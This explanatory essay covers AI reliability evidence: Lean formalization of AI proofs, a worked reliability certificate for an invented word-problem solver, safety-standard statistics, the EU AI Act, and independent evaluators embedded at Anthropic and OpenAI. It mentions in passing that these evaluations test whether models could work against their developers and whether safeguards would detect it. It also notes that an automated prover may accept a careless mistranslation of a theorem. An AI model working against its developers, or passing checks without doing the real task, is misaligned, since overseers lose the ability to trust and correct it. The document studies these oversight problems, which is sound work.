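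In Lean, the operation that finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The simpler equation x + y = n, with two unknowns, has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so N does not exist. But in a careless translation, N is 0 and r is 1, and the identity has a valid proof. A system that stops at the first version Lean accepts may well settle on that translation.

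### When a different argument matters

De Moura told Cole that "mistakes in stating problems are serious," but that a difference in how the proof goes is much less concerning if the solution is still correct. Lean verifies every proof, and a theorem's correctness does not depend on whether people can read its proof. De Moura also questioned whether another AI tool is the right remedy.

De Moura is right that a valid proof of a matching statement is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, whatever method the proof uses. A Lean proof that follows the paper's method closely but proves only a weaker theorem leaves the paper's main claim unsupported.

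Readers who want to use the argument also need to know whether Lean checked its lemmas as written. A mathematician might cite the written lemma from the Navier–Stokes paper, with its m + 4 derivatives, assuming Lean had checked it, when only the written proof supports that version of the bound.

Authors who doubt their own proofs also need the formal argument to match the written one. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, recommends formalizing such a proof to see whether any step fails. The best-known case is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to check a proof. A team led by Johan Commelin finished it in July 2022. A formal proof that used a different argument would have confirmed the theorem without showing whether the original argument worked.

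*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes PISTIS, a system that splits a written proof into segments and formalizes each one separately. If the argument has a gap, the formalization fails at that point, whereas an ordinary automatic search might avoid the gap by finding a different argument. The paper demonstrates the system only on Euclid's geometry, where the proofs are much shorter and simpler than those in current research.

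### Proof as human understanding

DeMillo and Lipton think neither kind of match is enough. Their example of a misleading statement is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow space inside gives 4. Euler had no precise way to exclude these shapes in 1750, and mathematicians took about another century of counterexamples and debate to find a good definition. DeMillo and Lipton argue that formal definitions of new objects need the same human scrutiny.

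This is a good argument for checking definitions, but a proof assistant would have helped Euler. If the formal definition of a polyhedron had allowed picture frames, no proof of his formula could have passed. But the software could not have shown which of the definitions that make the formula true was the right one. A proof for a definition that allows only cubes would pass, and the theorem would be almost worthless.

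DeMillo and Lipton also predict that refining definitions will never end for truly interesting theorems, so formal provers will always report failure. This already looks wrong, because Fermat's Last Theorem has a Lean proof and a statement short enough for any mathematician to check.

Their objection to unreadable proofs would hold even if every statement were right. They argue that such a proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified, while a valuable proof gives other people ideas to use elsewhere. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) pairs this argument with the mathematician William Thurston's view that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, took a similar position in a declaration that Bastounis and colleagues quote. It describes solving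 problems as only a tool and proxy for understanding.

Friedman, writing on Proofs and Prompts, gives a reason software cannot fully take over this work. A deductive proof is a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic, and Lean can fill the skeptic's role. But mathematicians also develop intuition by doubting a claim and trying to refute it, and they lose that practice if they leave the skeptic's role to a program.

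Learning only whether a statement is true can still be very useful. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's result on the zeta function removes an unproved assumption from many other theorems, and four other papers in the release cite it. DeMillo and Lipton reply that a theorem of the form "if A, then B" is valid whether or not A is true, and that nobody systematically goes back to delete the "if". That is correct, but anyone who wants to use B still needs to know whether A is true.

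The objection therefore limits what a Lean proof is good for, but gives no reason to doubt that the formal statement is true. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* concludes that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right in 1979 that acceptance is social, but wrong about where the social process would end up. People now read definitions as part of that process, and this work is far from complete. In mid-November, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Axiom's definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

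## What a reliability certificate can say and when it lapses

Most answers that people want from an AI system don't come with a formal proof, so users have to rely on test results. The short certificate for Quadrant 2.1 covered a simple population in which every problem had the same form. Here is a full certificate for an invented successor that solves algebra word problems and may decline to answer.

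### A model certificate

1. **System:** Quadrant 3.0, in the build of 28 August 2026, with the checksum of its files.
2. **Tools and settings:** a calculator, no web access, no memory between problems, the default prompt, and one attempt per problem.
3. **Task population:** the 410,000 algebra word problems in English that pupils typed into one homework service in September and October 2026, each equally likely. Of those that Quadrant answers, 90% need one step and 10% need several.
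4. **Error:** a final answer that does not equal the correct one, or a definite answer to a problem that has none. The working does not count. "I don't know" is not an error.
5. **Graders:** two teachers mark each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements. They caught 196 of 200 wrong answers from older builds, which the testers had mixed in without telling them.
6. **Result:** the testers drew 2,000 problems at random. Quadrant answered 1,900 and got 8 wrong, of which 1 was a one-step problem and 7 were multi-step problems.
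7. **Error bound and confidence:** at most 1 wrong answer in 100, with 95% confidence. By the same method, at most 4 in 1,000 for one-step problems and 8 in 100 for multi-step problems.
8. **Coverage:** at least 94% of problems, with 95% confidence.
9. **Adversarial results:** the testers tried 5,000 variants with new names, new numbers or irrelevant facts. The worst weakness was irrelevant prices. On 100 fresh problems with a price added, Quadrant got 12 wrong.
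10. **Exclusions:** diagrams, proofs, other languages, and problems that someone wrote to mislead the system. The certificate makes no claim about any single answer.
11. **Tester:** an outside laboratory, which drew the problems and hired the graders. The developer paid a fixed fee in advance and could not stop publication.
12. **Expiry:** 31 March 2027. The certificate lapses earlier if anyone changes the build, tools or settings, or if multi-step problems exceed 11% of the problems answered in any month. It is void if the developer had the test problems before the test.

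The certificate includes a checksum, a short code computed from the files, because a company can change a hosted model without renaming it. The tools matter too, because a system can fail even when every component seems to work. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

The graders marked 8 of 1,900 answers wrong, so we can be 97.5% confident that they would mark at most 0.83% of Quadrant's answers wrong. They caught 196 of 200 planted wrong answers, so we can also be 97.5% confident that they notice at least 95% of wrong answers. Dividing 0.83% by 0.95 gives an upper bound of 0.87% on the true error rate, with at least 95% confidence because the two 2.5% risks add up to at most 5%. If the graders also marked some right answers wrong, the true error rate is even lower.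 A weak point is that the planted answers came from older builds, whose mistakes may be easier to spot.

Quadrant is weak on problems with irrelevant prices but still meets the overall 1% bound because few pupils write such problems. For a shop that wanted Quadrant to answer questions about its price list, the 12 failures would matter more than the bound.

### What voids the certificate

A new build has no test results of its own, so the developer has to retest whatever the change affects. For systems that learn while in use, Pan and colleagues recommend treating each retained update as a repair that creates a new version, which has to qualify again. Under that rule, the certificate for a system that updates itself nightly would lapse within a day.

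Leaked test problems make the measured error rate too low. Suppose a system is wrong on 2% of new problems, but half of the test problems were in its training data and it gets all of those right. The test will show an error rate of about 1%. If problems leak after the test, the certificate is unaffected because the certified build no longer changes, but those problems are useless for testing the next build. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government program that avoids leaked problems by testing models on data they have never seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text.

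Pupils copy many problems from textbooks that Quadrant may have seen in training. These problems do not bias the test if the random sample contains the same share of them as real use does.

A developer can also undermine a test without seeing any of the problems. Suppose a company has 14 builds, each with an error rate exactly at the certified limit, and has each one tested on a separate sample. Each build has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is up to

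1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%.

If a company publishes only the test its system passed, the stated 95% confidence is meaningless. Registering each test before it starts and publishing every result fixes this.

### When the questions change

The same build can become much less reliable in use if people start asking harder questions. Suppose Quadrant's true error rates are 0.1% on one-step problems and 4% on multi-step problems. If a share h of the problems it answers are multi-step, its overall error rate is

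(1 − h) × 0.1% + h × 4%.

| Share of multi-step problems | Error rate | Compared with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (as in the test) | 0.49% | – |
| 30% | 1.27% | 2.6 times |
| 50% | 2.05% | 4.2 times |
| 80% | 3.22% | 6.6 times |

When pupils practice for exams, the share of harder problems might rise from 10% to 50%. The error rate would then quadruple to about twice the certified limit, even though the system's accuracy on each kind of problem stayed the same.

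The 11% limit in the expiry clause allows for the worst case, in which all of Quadrant's errors are on multi-step problems. The overall error rate would then rise in proportion to the share of multi-step problems, so the calculated bound of 0.87% would become 0.96% at a share of 11%. The share is easy to check each month because a program can sort problems by type without knowing their answers. Pan and colleagues also suggest tracking how often a system abstains, and a rise in "I don't know" answers would be another early sign of harder questions.

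Separate bounds remain useful after such a shift, as long as problems within each group stay about as hard as before. A school where half the problems are multi-step can combine the two bounds and get 0.5 × 0.4% + 0.5 × 8% = 4.2%. This combined bound is higher than the likely error rate of 2% because the test included only 190 answers to multi-step problems.

### IEC 61508 and its critics

Engineers have for years had a table for this kind of evidence in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and an annex lists how many times existing software must have worked without a failure to qualify for each level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table. This is the part for systems that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system.

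| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The figures in the 95% column come from applying the rule of three to the strict end of each range. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. Quadrant 2.1's 300 right answers match the figure for SIL 1. Quadrant 3.0's bound is also 1%, but it isn't in the table because it made eight errors and the table assumes none. For systems that run continuously, SIL 4 requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, which is the same obstacle engineers described in 1993.

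Daniels and Tudor reject the table's use for most software because the statistics assume that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. In one of their examples, a program with a counter that overflows works 65,535 times in a row and then fails. Those successes would be more than enough for SIL 3 at 99% confidence. In another, a program that mishandles 29 February starts on 1 March 2016 and runs for 35,040 hours before failing. They add that running a million copies for an hour each gives little evidence about whether one copy will run for two hours.

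These are good objections to extrapolating from a service record, but they are weaker against a test like Quadrant's, in which the system has no memory and each problem is drawn at random from a fixed population. The chance of an error is then the same on every draw, even if the system always fails on the same problems. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple safety interlock with no memory. But a certificate still assumes that next month's problems will resemble last month's, so it needs an expiry date.

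Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, prescribes how to develop and check a program but does not assign it a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor report that in almost 30 years, investigators have not blamed the loss of any airliner in passenger service on software that failed to meet its requirements under this standard or its predecessor. Several accidents did involve software that met bad requirements. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus overran the runway partly because its software, as specified, waited for weight on both main landing gear struts before deploying the spoilers and reverse thrust.

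In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to the debate they helped start and still defend the use of probabilities. They argue that good practice does not guarantee a reliable product, and that users of IEC 61508 have never agreed on what following its recommendations proves. Even the dispute about which practices work best is about how often the resulting systems fail. They consider it a benefit of the method when the calculation shows little ground for confidence.

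### Assurance cases

Littlewood and Strigini now put more emphasis on doubts about a test's assumptions. Computers can run far more test cases than they could in 1990, so the greater worry is often whether the test setup and the program that judges the results are correct.

Suppose a system's error rate is above the certified limit. If the test's assumptions hold, it has at most a 5% chance of passing. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that an assumption is false, for example because the sample was not really random, and that the system then always passes. Its chance of passing is now up to

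0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%.

No number of extra test problems can bring this below 10%. The tester needs evidence that the sample really was random.

An assurance case is a written argument that presents such evidence along with the test results. It starts with a main claim, such as "Quadrant errs at most once in 100 answers", and divides it into smaller claims about the sample, the graders and the build, each with its own evidence. Pan and colleagues call their version a reliability case. It states the operating conditions, the measurements, the tests and the events that require new evidence.

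One example uses 479 occasions on which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode in California. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 points. But the events varied more than a simple model of independent events predicts. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the data no longer gave clear evidence of improvement.

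An assurance case can be as misleading as a test if its author includes only favorable evidence. Its advantage is that a critic can attack a particular step in its argument.

### NIST's draft and the EU AI Act

Neither of the main official texts on measuring AI performance requires a certificate like Quadrant's. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guide is voluntary and covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. It recommends reporting qualified claims, meaning claims that state their limits.

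Princeton University researchers supported this practice in their comment. They also asked evaluators not to present a single run as proof of reliable capability, or higher accuracy as proof of higher reliability. They wanted each claim to state whether a person will check the system's work, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for a system that acts alone. The model certificate would benefit from such a clause, since a 1% error rate matters less to a teacher who reviews the answers than to a pupil who copies them.

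The EU AI Act goes further because it is law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the system's accuracy and how they measured it. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and does not require a confidence level, so a provider could declare "99% accurate" after a small test unless the technical standards require more.

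These duties do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment delaying them took effect on 27 July 2026. National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education, credit and law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply.

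The duties depend on what a system is for, not on how well it reasons. A homework helper would probably not count as high-risk, but the same model would if its developer sold it for marking exams.

### Who may certify

Anyone can write a reliability certificate without a license, and the EU AI Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. A developer knows its system best but profits from a good result. Outside assessors have less reason to favor the system, though they need the developer to give them access.

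In autumn 2026, two companies began to give outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and argues that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require some redactions.

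METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and did so.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. Anthropic's Pip White refused, and accepted in a letter of 4 December that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

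OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets them out for a six-week project:

- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve its staff.
- OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.
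- OpenAI may request redactions. Transluce may say if these affected its conclusions.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project involving six people over four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but finds they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

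Some critics doubt that employee-like access is enough to make an evaluator independent. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not such a check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Gyges also objects that METR's authority depends on Anthropic's permission. METR's report shows that evaluators can publish uncomfortable limits on their own work, but it does not resolve the objection about permission.

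These projects mostly examine whether models could work against their developers, and how well the companies' safeguards would detect it. None of them certifies an error rate, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar method, in which the developer states its safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or refute them.

Reliability testing needs less trust than most of this work, because an outsider can repeat it without seeing the developer's internal documents. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The developer should keep the certified build available until the certificate expires so that outsiders can repeat the tests. The outsider should choose the problems and the graders,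 since those choices could most easily favor the developer.

### Whether certification helps

A certificate requires a developer to define "reliable" before anyone sees the results. It also lets buyers compare two systems on the same population, or use the separate bounds to work out what to expect on their own mix of questions. Without one, a buyer has only benchmark scores, which usually have no defined population or expiry date.

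People may read the certificate as a guarantee. An advertisement that calls Quadrant "certified 99% accurate" leaves out the coverage, the weakness with prices and the expiry date. If the homework service gives a million answers a month, up to 10,000 could be wrong without making the certificate false. Pupils may check their answers less carefully because of the label. Developers could also choose an easy population, get an excellent bound and rely on buyers not to read the population's definition.

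Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on how people use the certificate. A bank that plans to check every hundredth answer can use a 1% bound directly. A label on a consumer product is more likely to mislead, unless it gives the expected number of wrong answers instead of a percentage and describes the questions it excludes.

### A perfect score from a vendor

Daniels and Tudor's paper claims that Modelworks, a tool that uses formal methods to find errors in software designs, found all 48 errors that the organizers of a 2018 trial had planted in the designs of six automotive functions. Tudor works for D-RisQ, which sells the tool. Modelworks is not a language model, but it is a reasoning system, and its perfect reported score shows how much a certificate can add.

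The trial meets some of the certificate's conditions. A group at the University of Warwick ran it, another company developed the measurement process, and the participants did not know where the errors were. But the paper does not name the version of the tool or report how often the tool raised false alarms. It also does not explain how the organizers chose the errors, so the population is unclear.

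If the 48 errors were a random sample of independent cases, a perfect score would support an upper bound of about 6% on the share of errors the tool misses. If the tool tends to find either all the errors in a function or none of them, the trial provides only six independent results, and the bound rises to 39%. To its credit, Modelworks also found a 49th error that nobody had planted. The list of known errors was therefore incomplete, and Modelworks may have missed others.

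The human reviewers in the trial also found all 48 planted errors, so the trial gives a buyer no reason to believe that the tool misses fewer errors than people do. It does suggest that the tool is faster, since in one case it cut the work from 52 hours to 10.
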